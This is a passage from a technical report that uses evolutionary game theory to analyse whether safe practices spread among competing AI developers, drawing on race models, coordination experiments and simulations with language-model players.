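In the general model, which allows several kinds of stag, Golman and Page prove that copying reaches effective cooperation from every starting state where best response does. If the rewards for both cooperation and predation grow without limit, and those for predation grow faster, copying reaches cooperation from almost every starting state, while best response reaches it from almost none. They attribute this to best response being greedy. Players switch only to the action with the highest payoff, so a moderately successful attempt at cooperation cannot spread. Copying may not have this advantage among developers who copy only their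 direct rivals.

Golman and Page show that when players copy one another, turning a naive action into an effective cooperative one can also move some starting states from the basin of cooperation to that of hare hunting. The change raises the average payoff, and the payoff of a different cooperative action may then fall below the average, so that action stops spreading. Under best response, the same change never turns cooperation into hare hunting.

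### Mixing two rules

Real developers may sometimes copy in proportion to payoffs and sometimes look only for the best action. A mixture of two rules can reach an outcome that neither would reach alone, as in a game that Golman (2010) constructs in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*.

One rule is imitate-the-best, under which a player observes a random member of the population and copies them only if their action currently has the highest payoff. The population then follows the same path as under best response, but at a different speed. The other rule is a form of copying that leads to the replicator equation. The game has five actions, whose payoffs depend on a large number N.

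| Action | Approximate payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | N times the share playing action 5 |
| 2 | ln N, minus N times the share playing action 3 or 4 |
| 3 | The share playing action 3 or 4 |
| 4 | Just under 1, whatever others do |
| 5 | −N² |

From almost any starting point, action 1 is the best response at first because it exploits action 5. Once action 5 becomes rare, what happens next depends on how many players still use actions 3 and 4.

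With imitate-the-best, actions 3, 4 and 5 all shrink at the same rate. By the time action 1 no longer does well, actions 3 and 4 are too rare to hurt action 2, so everyone ends up playing action 2. With the replicator equation, action 5's very low payoff puts the payoffs of actions 3 and 4 above average, and their growth eliminates action 2. Action 4 leads until action 1 disappears, after which action 3 has a slightly higher payoff and takes over.

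When players use both rules, actions 3 and 4 decline more slowly than action 5. They remain common enough to lower action 2's payoff but become too rare for action 3 to do well. Action 4 earns a payoff of almost 1 in any population, so it takes over.

Golman proves that this happens for any mixture of the two rules, however little weight one of them has, provided N is large enough. How large N must be can depend on the weight, so the theorem does not imply that a 1% chance of using another rule would matter in a given industry.

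### Why comparing actions in pairs is not enough

A safety practice can beat each of two alternatives separately but fail when both are present. Suppose Safe always earns a payoff of 1, while each of two shortcuts earns 20 against the other and 0 against itself or Safe. If only one shortcut is available, Safe always earns more and takes over from any starting share above zero.

If 80% of developers start Safe and 10% use each shortcut, each shortcut earns 20 × 0.1 = 2, twice as much as Safe, so Safe disappears. The same happens whenever both shortcuts start above 5%, which covers 81% of the triangle. Safe's basin is therefore the whole range against either shortcut alone, but less than 19% of the triangle against both together. This holds under both copying and best response. Raising the payoff of 20 can make Safe's basin as small as desired.

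Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, identify this problem for the replicator equation and give a way around it. By comparing strategies three at a time, they prove a minimum basin size for an equilibrium, however many rival strategies there are. In the example above, their theorem guarantees that Safe prevails if the two shortcuts start with a combined share below 2.5%. This bound is conservative, since the true limit is 10% when the shortcuts start with equal shares.

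Dal Bó and Pujals apply the theorem to repeated prisoner's dilemmas with patient players and rare mistakes. In these games, the strategy "win-stay-lose-shift" repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Its basin stays at least a fixed size whatever other strategies enter, unlike that of "always defect".

### Copying actions that never pay best

Copying does not always eliminate a strictly dominated action, even though another action always earns more. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, explain that the replicator equation and similar rules eliminate such actions because they do not favour an action for being rare or common. Dominated actions can survive under other plausible kinds of copying that do favour actions for either reason.

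Suppose Unsafe strictly dominates Safe. A developer reconsidering its choice looks at three others, lists the different actions it sees and picks one from the list at random. It then adopts that action with probability 0.5 if it is Unsafe and 0.45 if it is Safe, because Unsafe has the higher payoff. Listing each action only once favours the rarer one. If 10% of developers play Safe, the developer picks Safe 13.6% of the time. This advantage outweighs the lower payoff when Safe is rare, so Safe settles at about 39% of the population. If developers looked at only one other developer, Safe would disappear.

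The developer in this example never compares its own payoff with the other's, so it can keep switching to a worse action. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated actions can also survive when developers do compare payoffs. Under the rules they study, a population that comes to rest must be at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a strictly dominated action, so these actions can survive only in games where the population keeps cycling. One of their simulated examples is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is a slightly worse copy of scissors. Dominated actions can survive whether the imitation rule favours common actions or rare ones.

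### When the rules agree

Copying and best response have the same basins in some games with three actions. For example, if developers choose among three standards and get a payoff of 1 when they match their partner and 0 otherwise, the standard with the largest initial share takes over under both rules.

Castro traces this kind of agreement to the lines in the triangle where two actions have equal payoffs. If two actions have the same payoff as each other against every other action, the population does not cross their line under either rule. With three equal standards, these lines separate all three outcomes.

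Castro's theorem on identical basins requires only one such line that does not pass through the equilibrium in question, but this condition is not always sufficient. In the earlier game with standards A and B and Unsafe, neither rule takes the population across the line where A and B are equally common. But all-Unsafe is at the end of that line and attracts starting states from both sides, so A's basin still differs between the rules.

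Castro also gives a condition for the two rules' basins to overlap substantially. There must be a mixed equilibrium in which players use every action, and copying must lead away from it towards the pure equilibrium. Castro argues that the overlap then includes a whole wedge of the triangle next to the pure equilibrium. The standards game has such a mixed equilibrium, at 40% A, 40% B and 20% Unsafe. Golman and Page's three-action family has none, so the boundaries of the two rules' basins can move towards different sides of the triangle.

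### Bounding a basin without simulation

When players have many actions, researchers usually run simulations to find where a starting state leads. Hirota derives a payoff-based test that can prove convergence under the replicator equation without simulation. The test applies to two populations that play each other, where players copy only members of their own population.

For each population, the test takes the ratio of the target action's share to the share of the most common alternative. The payoffs put a lower limit on how fast each ratio grows, given the other population's ratio. Combining these limits gives a number for each starting state. If the number is positive, both populations are guaranteed to reach the target. If it is negative and there are more than two actions, the test is inconclusive.

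In one example, the target pays each player 2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. The other three actions form a game of rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both populations are certain to converge on the target if it is more than 1.5 times as common as each alternative in both. The full test also guarantees convergence from a state where about 96% of the second population plays the target but only 10% of the first does, and one alternative is seven times as common as the target in the first. The target's share of the second population falls at first, but its large lead there makes up for its deficit in the first population.

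Hirota measured how much of the basin the test finds, using 100 random games for each number of actions and 2,000 starting states per game. The last column counts states that pass at least one of 16 versions of the test.

| Actions per player | Reach the target in simulation | Pass the basic test | Pass any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
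| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The test identifies the basin exactly in coordination games with two actions, but only a very small part of it in games with five or six. It can still help during a simulation, because every path that leads to the target eventually enters the region where the test succeeds.

Hirota also gives a simpler guarantee for games with more than two players. In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 1/2, where each developer is drawn from a separate population, all three populations are guaranteed to become all-Safe if each starts with more than 75% Safe. When the three start with equal shares of Safe, the exact threshold is about 71%.

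## Models of the AI race with two and three developers

Most of the games so far used stylised payoffs or examples built to make the tests give different results. Models of the AI race derive payoffs from how fast developers advance, how likely a disaster is and what the winner gains. With these payoffs and three developers, the tests give conflicting results over a range of risks that would pose no difficulty for two developers.

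### Two developers

In the race model of Han and colleagues, two developers compete to complete W steps first and win a prize B, which they share if they finish together. A Safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost. An Unsafe developer avoids the cost and completes s > 1 steps per round. Each round, the developers also divide a small market income in proportion to their speed. With probability p_r, an Unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

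Suppose the prize is close enough that B/W is far larger than the income from any single round. Two Safe developers then take W rounds and earn half of B/W each per round. An Unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so winning alone earns it s times B/W per round if it avoids a disaster. In units of B/W, and with q = (1 − p_r)s, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
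|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

All-Safe gives a higher payoff than all-Unsafe if q < 1, or equivalently p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safe is the better reply to a rival that plays each action half the time if 1/2 > q + q/2, which requires q < 1/3, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds for p_r are 0.333 and 0.778.

Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, because imitation by pairwise comparison favours Unsafe although developers would earn more if all were Safe. They call Unsafe risk-dominant throughout this zone, but adoption is a coordination game in only part of it. Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival only if q is below 1/2. In that case,

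w(x) = x(1/2 − q) − (1 − x)q/2, and x* = q/(1 − q).

With s = 1.5, the risk of disaster determines which game the developers play.

| Disaster risk p_r | Game | Action that imitation favours | Outcome that pays developers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.333 | Unsafe strictly dominates | Unsafe | All-Unsafe |
| 0.333 to 0.667 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe | All-Safe |
| 0.667 to 0.778 | Coordination, x* above 1/2 | Unsafe | All-Safe |
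| Above 0.778 | Coordination, x* below 1/2 | Safe | All-Safe |

Three quarters of the dilemma zone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, including the case p_r = 0.6 that Han and colleagues use to illustrate it. In that case there is no tipping point, and developers would return to Unsafe once a temporary subsidy ended. At p_r = 0.75, however, the tipping point is 60% of developers playing Safe, so a temporary subsidy that raised the share above that could have a permanent effect.

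These thresholds depend on measuring payoffs per round. If developers compared their total winnings from one race, the speed advantage would decide who wins but would not make the prize larger. Then q would be 1 − p_r, and all-Safe would give developers a higher payoff than all-Unsafe at any positive risk. Dividing by time is reasonable if a winner can move on to another race of equal value, but less so if the prize is lasting supremacy that a developer can win only once.

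### Adding a third developer

An appendix to Han and colleagues' paper extends the race to any number of developers. Any Unsafe developer still beats every Safe one, and tied winners divide the prize equally. With three developers and a nearby prize, the payoffs are:

| Rivals playing Safe | Safe earns | Unsafe earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | q | a = 1/3 − q |
| 1 | 0 | q/2 | b = q/2 |
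| 0 | 0 | q/3 | c = q/3 |

Adoption is a coordination game if q is below 1/3. One condition for imitation to favour Safe, the average-gain test in the appendix, is that q must be below 1/(nH_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For three developers, this limit is 2/11.

The other two tests are not in the paper, but their thresholds follow from the same payoffs. The basin test, a > 2b + c, becomes 1/3 − q > q + q/3, so q must be below 1/7. The Harsanyi–Selten test, a³ > 2abc + c³, holds if q is below about 0.205. With s = 1.5, Safe passes the Harsanyi–Selten test if p_r is above 0.863, the average-gain test if it is above 0.879, and the basin test if it is above 0.905. With two developers, the threshold for all three tests is 0.778.

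| Disaster risk p_r | Tipping point, two developers | Tipping point, three developers | Tests that Safe passes with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.70 | None |
| 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.63 | Harsanyi–Selten |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.52 | Harsanyi–Selten and average-gain |
| 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.44 | All three |

The range of disagreement is narrow, but adding a third developer changes the tipping point greatly throughout. At p_r = 0.8, an industry whose developers race in pairs would move towards Safe once 43% of them had adopted it, compared with 90% if they raced in threes.

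Han and colleagues use p_r = 0.9 as their two-developer example of a race in which safe practices prevail. With three developers, Safe is still risk-dominant at that risk in both senses, but Unsafe has the larger basin. Under their settings of N = 100, β = 0.1, B = 10,000 and W = 100, with only the prize counted and developers rarely experimenting, the long-run odds of all-Safe against all-Unsafe are about 16 million to 1. But an industry that starts all-Unsafe would need roughly nine billion experiments on average before Safe took over, compared with about 14,000 when developers race in pairs.

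The average-gain test describes imitation by pairwise comparison whether or not Safe becomes more attractive with each additional Safe rival. Justifying the test by slightly uncertain payoffs does require that condition, and the race does not meet it. The first Safe rival makes Safe less attractive, because an Unsafe developer then shares the prize with one other developer instead of two, which raises its advantage from q/3 to q/2.

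The gap between the tests widens as the number of developers grows. If each rival chooses by coin toss, q must be below 1/(2ⁿ − 1) to pass the basin test, whereas the average-gain limit falls much more slowly. The table below gives the lowest disaster risk at which each condition holds when s = 1.5.

| Developers in a race | Coordination game | Average-gain test | Basin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
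| 3 | 0.778 | 0.879 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.942 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.9993 |

All-Safe gives developers a higher payoff than all-Unsafe when p_r is above 0.333, regardless of how many developers there are. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that the dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors. They explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then wins.

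All these results assume that developers can copy others outside their own race. If the three racers are the whole industry, copying leads any mix of Safe and Unsafe developers to all-Unsafe, because the Safe developers win no prize. This happens even at p_r = 0.99, where Safe passes every test.

### Who bears the disaster, and who sees it

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the Unsafe developer. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which Safe rivals lose some or all of their payoffs. When the prize is near, neither of their thresholds changes, because a Safe developer that faces an Unsafe one has no prize to lose.

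That result assumes that a disaster affects only earnings from the current race. Suppose instead that a disaster also costs each of the three developers as much as it would earn in an all-Safe race, perhaps because governments shut down part of the industry. Suppose too that the chance of disaster is p_r whenever anyone is Unsafe. A developer with two Safe rivals now has another reason to be Safe, because its choice alone determines whether there is any risk. This raises a by p_r/3. The values of b and c stay the same, because with an Unsafe rival the risk is p_r whatever the developer does.

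At p_r = 0.8 and s = 1.5, the shared loss raises a from 0.03 to 0.30 and lowers the tipping point from 0.90 to 0.56. Safe goes from failing all three tests to passing the average-gain and Harsanyi–Selten tests. A shared disaster can make adoption of Safe much easier, but it gives no extra reason to choose Safe to a developer that expects someone else to be Unsafe anyway.

Modelling developers as imitators is harder to justify when disasters take time to appear. Under pairwise comparison, developers respond to average payoffs, which already include the losses from disasters. A real developer may see a rival's product launch and revenue years before it learns whether the rival's shortcuts were dangerous.

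If only a fraction f of eventual disasters have happened by the time developers choose whom to copy, they behave as if q were (1 − fp_r)s. At p_r = 0.9 and s = 1.5, Safe passes the average-gain test only if f is above 86% with two developers or about 98% with three. Even a small delay in disasters can therefore make copying favour Unsafe in a race that Safe would win if everyone knew the true payoffs. Developers who choose a best response face the same problem if they estimate the risk from past disasters, but they could also use safety tests or forecasts to anticipate future ones.

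### Conditional safety

Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that starts Safe and then repeats its rival's previous action. Such reciprocity often supports cooperation in repeated games, but it has almost no effect when the prize is close. An Unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it after the conditional developer switches to Unsafe. The rival still wins the whole prize, so conditional and unconditional safety have the same threshold of 1 − 1/(3s).

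Reciprocity has more influence when the prize is remote and developers care mainly about market income in each round. With a market income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of unsafe work being detected, imitation favours unconditional safety over Unsafe if p_r is above 0.636, and conditional safety over Unsafe if p_r is above 0.25. Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe only if p_r is above 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that developers in long races can be too cautious for their collective benefit, and that policy may need to encourage risk-taking.

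Part of this conclusion comes from the formula for the conditional strategy's payoff. Against an Unsafe rival, a conditional developer is Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the formula does not reduce its payoff for the risk of disaster. If the conditional developer faced the same risk as its rival, imitation would favour conditional safety only when p_r was above 0.5. All-Safe yields a higher payoff above the same threshold, so the excess caution would disappear.

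Monitoring can also cause excess caution, and this effect does not depend on the conditional strategy. If unsafe work has a 50% chance of detection in each round, and a developer who is caught loses that round's income, imitation favours unconditional safety at every level of disaster risk. But all-Safe earns developers more only if p_r is above 0.333. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so "too cautious" here does not account for any harm that unsafe products do to the public.

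The number of developers also matters in long races. If three Safe developers share an income of 4, each has only 1/3 left after the safety cost, and if four share it, they have nothing left. Without monitoring, two developers therefore earn more under all-Safe than under all-Unsafe when the risk is above 0.5, but three do so only when it is above 0.75.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds developers that try to change a rival's speed. A punisher always plays Safe and slows down any rival that played Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to share technology. Punishing also slows the punisher. Developers revise their strategies by pairwise comparison in a population of 100, with β = 0.01 in the main simulations.

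Suppose punishment slows both developers by the same amount, z. If z is at least s, neither makes any progress after the first round. Punishers then have the advantage over Unsafe developers whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone. If z is smaller, the Unsafe developer still wins, but only after r = (W − z)/(s − z) rounds. The punisher then has the advantage if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

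The published formula has 2Wr, but the paper's own derivation gives 2W/r, which is used here. With s = 1.5, W = 100 and z = 1.125, the threshold is 0.557, compared with 0.778 without punishment. Punishment lowers the threshold by making the prize arrive later. If developers cared only about their total winnings, slowing both equally would change nothing unless it stopped the Unsafe developer altogether.

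Punishment can reverse the outcome of the race if it slows the Unsafe rival a lot and the punisher only a little. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the Unsafe rival by 1, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, and the punisher wins a 100-step race. Punishers can then displace Unsafe developers even at low risks, where payoffs would have been higher if all developers were Unsafe. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* calls this over-regulation.

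A rewarder is also always Safe, and gives up some of its own speed to help Safe rivals advance. If the reward adds 3 steps per round to a rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the rewarder's, rewarders have the advantage over Unsafe developers when p_r is above 0.444. But they remain rare, because developers that are Safe without giving rewards receive the same help and keep all their own speed. In the dilemma zone, the population tends to move from Unsafe to rewarding, then to Safe without rewards, and back to Unsafe. Rewards do not cause over-regulation at low risks, because Unsafe developers can still displace Safe ones.

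Pledges let developers learn about a rival's intentions before the race begins. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models agreements that take effect only if both developers sign. A developer following the main strategy signs, plays Safe if the rival also signs, and punishes a rival that signs but breaks the agreement. If the rival refuses to sign, the developer plays Unsafe. Developers following other strategies sign but leave punishment to others, sign and cheat, refuse and play Unsafe, or refuse and play Safe anyway.

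With W = 100, B = 10,000, s = 1.5 and β = 1, developers that openly refuse the agreement and play Unsafe prevail when the risk is low, signatories that punish cheats prevail when it is intermediate, and developers that play Safe without an agreement prevail when it is high. Because the punishment applies only to signatories, it does not suppress Unsafe development at low risks. The results are similar when an outside institution, rather than the rival, punishes cheats.

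The payoffs show why a conditional pledge succeeds where conditional safety fails. Without cheats or a cost of signing, two signatories earn 1/2 each. If only one developer signs, both play Unsafe and earn q/2 each. When q is below 1, signing therefore gains (1 − q)/2 against another signatory and loses nothing against a refuser, so there is no tipping point.

The same reasoning works for three developers if the pledge binds only when all three sign. A developer that signs then gains (1 − q)/3 if both rivals sign, and otherwise signing makes no difference. A refuser never earns more than a signatory, so even three developers that copy only one another would have no reason to abandon the pledge. This extends the published model, which covers only pairs, and it assumes that signatories keep their word. A cheat could still win the prize against Safe signatories, and Han and colleagues find that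 cheats can survive when punishment is inefficient.

### Unequal developers

The models so far give every developer the same speed and opportunities, but a clear leader faces different incentives. If one developer is so far ahead that it would win even by being Safe while its rivals were Unsafe, being Unsafe would multiply its expected payoff by q. It therefore prefers Safe whenever q is below 1, whatever the others do. With s = 1.5, q is below 1 when the disaster risk is above 0.333. If the lead shrinks until an Unsafe rival could overtake the leader, the leader's choice again depends on what the others do.

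Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, study developers with different numbers of rivals. They put developers on a network, where each runs a separate two-developer race with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Each developer then compares its total with a randomly chosen neighbour's under the pairwise comparison rule, with β = 1.

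On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as in a well-mixed population. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many more links than the rest, Safe becomes much more common in the dilemma zone for short races. The effect is strongest when a developer's neighbours tend to be linked to one another.

How a hub's income changes as its neighbours copy it can help explain this. A Safe hub earns nothing from an Unsafe neighbour but 1/2 from a Safe one, so its income grows as Safe spreads around it. An Unsafe hub earns q from a Safe neighbour but only q/2 from an Unsafe one, so its income falls as Unsafe spreads. Being copied therefore makes a Safe hub more attractive to copy and an Unsafe hub less attractive.

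The advantage of having hubs depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the outcome is close to the one on a grid. Whether hubs help therefore depends on whether developers imitate the largest firm or the one that does best per race.

Hubs can also spread a practice if they adopt it permanently. In short races with p_r = 0.5 and s = 1.5, making the most connected developers always Safe greatly reduces unsafe work among the rest, even though each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which Unsafe would take over a well-mixed population. In long races, one permanently Safe developer in a population of 1,000 is usually enough to make everyone Safe if it occupies the largest hub. The same influence can suppress risk-taking that would benefit developers. Without such committed developers, hubs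 in long races tend to spread unsafe practices, sometimes even when payoffs would be higher if everyone were Safe.

### When a safety agreement needs only some developers

In the race, a single Unsafe developer denies every Safe developer the prize. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* considers safety agreements that succeed once enough members of a group cooperate. Each member starts with an endowment of 1 and must give up part of it to cooperate. If too few cooperate, everyone in the group risks losing some of their endowment. The model has a population of 100 in groups of up to 20, and uses pairwise comparison with β = 5 and a 10% rate of random experimentation.

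Cooperation benefits a member only if its own contribution takes the group over the threshold. Suppose cooperating costs 0.1, failure has an expected cost of 0.5, and a group of three needs two cooperators. A member with exactly one cooperating partner gains 0.4 by joining in. With none or two, it loses 0.1. All-Safe is therefore not an equilibrium, because the third cooperator would do better to leave the work to the other two. For a large population,

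w(x) = 0.5 × 2x(1 − x) − 0.1.

Cooperating yields a higher payoff than not cooperating when between 11% and 89% of the population cooperates. If the share starts above 11%, imitation leads to a stable mixture in which 89% cooperate. If all three members had to cooperate, the game would be the usual stag hunt, with h = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member is less likely to decide the outcome. The next table uses the same costs and requires at least half of the group to cooperate.

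| Group size | Cooperators needed | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 57% |
| 20 | 10 | None | None; all-Unsafe is the only stable outcome |

These calculations agree with the general finding of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* that smaller groups, less burdensome commitments and a greater perceived risk of failure all help cooperation. The paper also warns that a stable mixture may be rare in the long run, because random changes keep returning the population to all-Unsafe when the threshold is high. The paper recommends that policymakers work with individual laboratories or professional bodies, start with a few light commitments, and let participants choose whether to join.

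The advice to use small groups assumes that each group bears the consequences of its own failure. That can be true of a laboratory's research standards. But if any developer's disaster would harm the whole industry, splitting developers into small groups with separate agreements does not reduce the number whose choices affect everyone. Small groups may still help a practice spread, because failing groups can copy successful ones.

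### Races between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the developers in races with two to five players. The round payoffs come from Han and colleagues' appendix, with a market income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and s = 1.5. A race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The developer furthest ahead wins 100, and tied leaders share it. Only winners can suffer a disaster, and its probability is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they were Unsafe.

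In this game, developers receive their total earnings from the race, so finishing sooner does not multiply the prize. If we count only the prize and assume that each player keeps to one action, q is again 1 − p_r. Pham and colleagues test maximum risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and only 0.9 makes a three-developer race a coordination game. At that risk, Safe passes all three tests because q = 0.1 is below 1/7.

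The two-developer evolutionary model that Pham and colleagues use for comparison includes strategies that copy the rival's previous action. It predicts Unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of choices at the three risks. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, never chose Unsafe at any of these risks when the prompt described the race as a technology competition. But it often failed to follow the game. Although it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, it answered only 22% correctly when asked to update the state of the race.

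Pham and colleagues describe their results for three to five players as exploratory, and the models in those races could not copy one another's strategies over time. Without an assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33% when it was last. When the prompt gave it one of the two highest levels on a six-point risk scale, it chose Unsafe more often as leader (63%) than in last place (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in about 85% of decisions whatever its position. The rate of Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased.

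## Experiments on coordination and learning rules

Laboratory games can show which outcome groups settle on and how players change their choices before they settle. Most coordination experiments use two players, for whom the basin, average-gain and Harsanyi–Selten tests always agree. These experiments can show whether basin size matters, but finding out which test predicts best requires larger groups.

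### Basin size with two players

Much of the evidence comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player can defect in every round ("always defect") or play grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. If the game is likely enough to continue, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so choosing between them is a stag hunt. As before, the basin of "always defect" is a range of beliefs about the other player.

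*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* relates the size of this basin to the behaviour of experienced players, using data on 996 participants in 18 treatments from a meta-study by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. Cooperation is consistently low when the basin covers more than half of the possible beliefs. Below one half, cooperation rises as the basin shrinks. The fitted curve puts first-round cooperation at 24% for a basin of 0.69, 50% for 0.33 and 85% for 0.04. Basin size therefore predicts more than risk dominance, which depends only on whether the basin is above or below one half.

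Earlier research cited in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) found that basin size also predicts choices in one-shot stag hunts. The paper's own experiment, with 606 Purdue University students, lets players enlarge the basin themselves. Two players are matched for three rounds. In each round, each player first decides whether to pay 15 points to raise the value of joint work for the rest of the match. Each investment adds 2 to 20 points, depending on the match. Each player then chooses a team task or an individual task. The individual task always pays 73 points, while the team task pays the current value of joint work if both choose it and 17 points to a player who chooses it alone.

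Joint work is worth 87 at the start, so the team task's basin is (87 − 73)/(87 − 17), or 1/5. The task becomes risk-dominant only when joint work is worth more than 129. But the students chose the team task 86% of the time, including in many games where it was risk-dominated. In matches where each investment added 6 points or less, joint work could never be worth more than 123. These should make up about 30% of matches, because the computer drew the increase at random from ten equally likely values. Even if every student chose the team task in all the other matches, they must have chosen it about half the time in these for the overall rate to reach 86%.

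The team task could survive despite its small basin, as an established safety practice could. Before any investment, the team task is the better choice if the partner will choose it with a probability above 80%, and the average partner chose it 86% of the time. Gill and colleagues also find that one player's investment made the other more likely to choose the team task in the same round, probably because it signalled an intention to cooperate.

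### Larger groups

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a well-known failure of coordination in large groups. Groups of 14 to 16 players each chose a number from 1 to 7, which can represent effort. Everyone benefited from a higher group minimum, but a player who chose more than the minimum was penalized. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is a strict equilibrium. Of these equilibria, 7 was the best for every player, but the groups failed to coordinate on it.

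This failure does little to distinguish between the three tests, because all three predict low effort unless the extra effort costs very little relative to its benefit. A choice between two effort levels is the stag hunt in which everyone must cooperate, with h equal to the cost of the extra effort divided by the benefit of a higher minimum. With 14 players, the Harsanyi–Selten test favours the higher level only if h is below about 0.14, and the other two tests set even lower limits.

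The failure also doesn't show how the players revised their choices. Everyone in a group gets the same benefit from the group's minimum effort, so whoever makes the least effort earns the most. Players who copy the highest earner move down to the minimum, as do players who best-respond to a low minimum. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) explains the pattern as gradual adaptation under uncertainty about what others will do, and finds that the pattern closely matches predictions from evolutionary stability.

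*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* offers a better comparison because it varies the group size while keeping the payoff table fixed. Its four main treatments had 252 participants, all undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 20 repeated games, with new random partners for each game and a 3/4 chance after every round that the game would continue. A player's payoff depended on their own choice and on whether everyone else in their group cooperated.

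| | All others cooperate | At least one other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cost $9 | $20 | $2 |
| Defect, cost $9 | $29 | $11 |
| Cooperate, cost $1 | $20 | $10 |
| Defect, cost $1 | $21 | $11 |

A player who follows the grim trigger instead of always defecting earns $9 or $1 less in the first round. If everyone else also follows it, the player earns $9 more in each later round. The game lasts three more rounds on average, so the expected total is $27. If each of the other n − 1 players follows the grim trigger with probability p, the expected gain is $27 × p^(n−1) minus the first-round loss. This is again the stag hunt in which everyone must cooperate, with h = 9/27 or 1/27.

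The paper extends the basin to larger groups by assuming either that the other players choose independently, as in the basin test, or that they all act alike, as in Güth's rule. For the same payoffs, the three tests give the following predictions.

| Players | Cost | Tipping point | Basin test | Average-gain test | Harsanyi–Selten test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
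| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

When the cost was $9, first-round cooperation in the last five games was 50.3% in groups of two and 3.5% in groups of four. This is strong evidence against the idea that players expect all the others to act alike, since that belief would make cooperation equally attractive in both group sizes. All three tests correctly predict the direction of the change, with less cooperation in the larger groups.

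Only the ten-player treatment separates the tests, and its results partly support the basin test. When group size alone increased, cooperation after the first round fell substantially, as the basin test predicts. When the cost changed along with group size to keep the tipping point the same, cooperation did not differ significantly. At the $1 cost, the average-gain and Harsanyi–Selten tests favour cooperation in groups of both four and ten.

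However, later cooperation is an imperfect measure of which strategy players prefer, because it depends on everyone having cooperated at the start, which is harder in a larger group. If 80% of players begin by cooperating, all members do so in 41% of four-player groups but only 11% of ten-player groups. Later cooperation would therefore fall in larger groups even if group size did not affect anyone's choice of strategy. First-round choices avoid this problem, but in the paper, basin size predicts them poorly in groups of more than two. The ten-player treatment also had only 60 participants in two sessions.

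### When groups change course

Some participants in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* switched from groups of four to groups of two, or from two to four, halfway through the session. Their earlier behaviour partly persisted at first, but with experience they moved towards the cooperation levels of participants whose group size had never changed.

Neither copying nor best response easily explains a recovery in cooperation after the switch from four players to two. In the four-player games with a $9 cost, only 3.5% of players started by cooperating, far below the two-player tipping point of 33%, so both rules would keep the population defecting. The participants seem to have changed their expectations when the game changed, without waiting for cooperation to become profitable. If developers do the same, a new law or a merger could restart coordination even if few of them had been Safe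 before.

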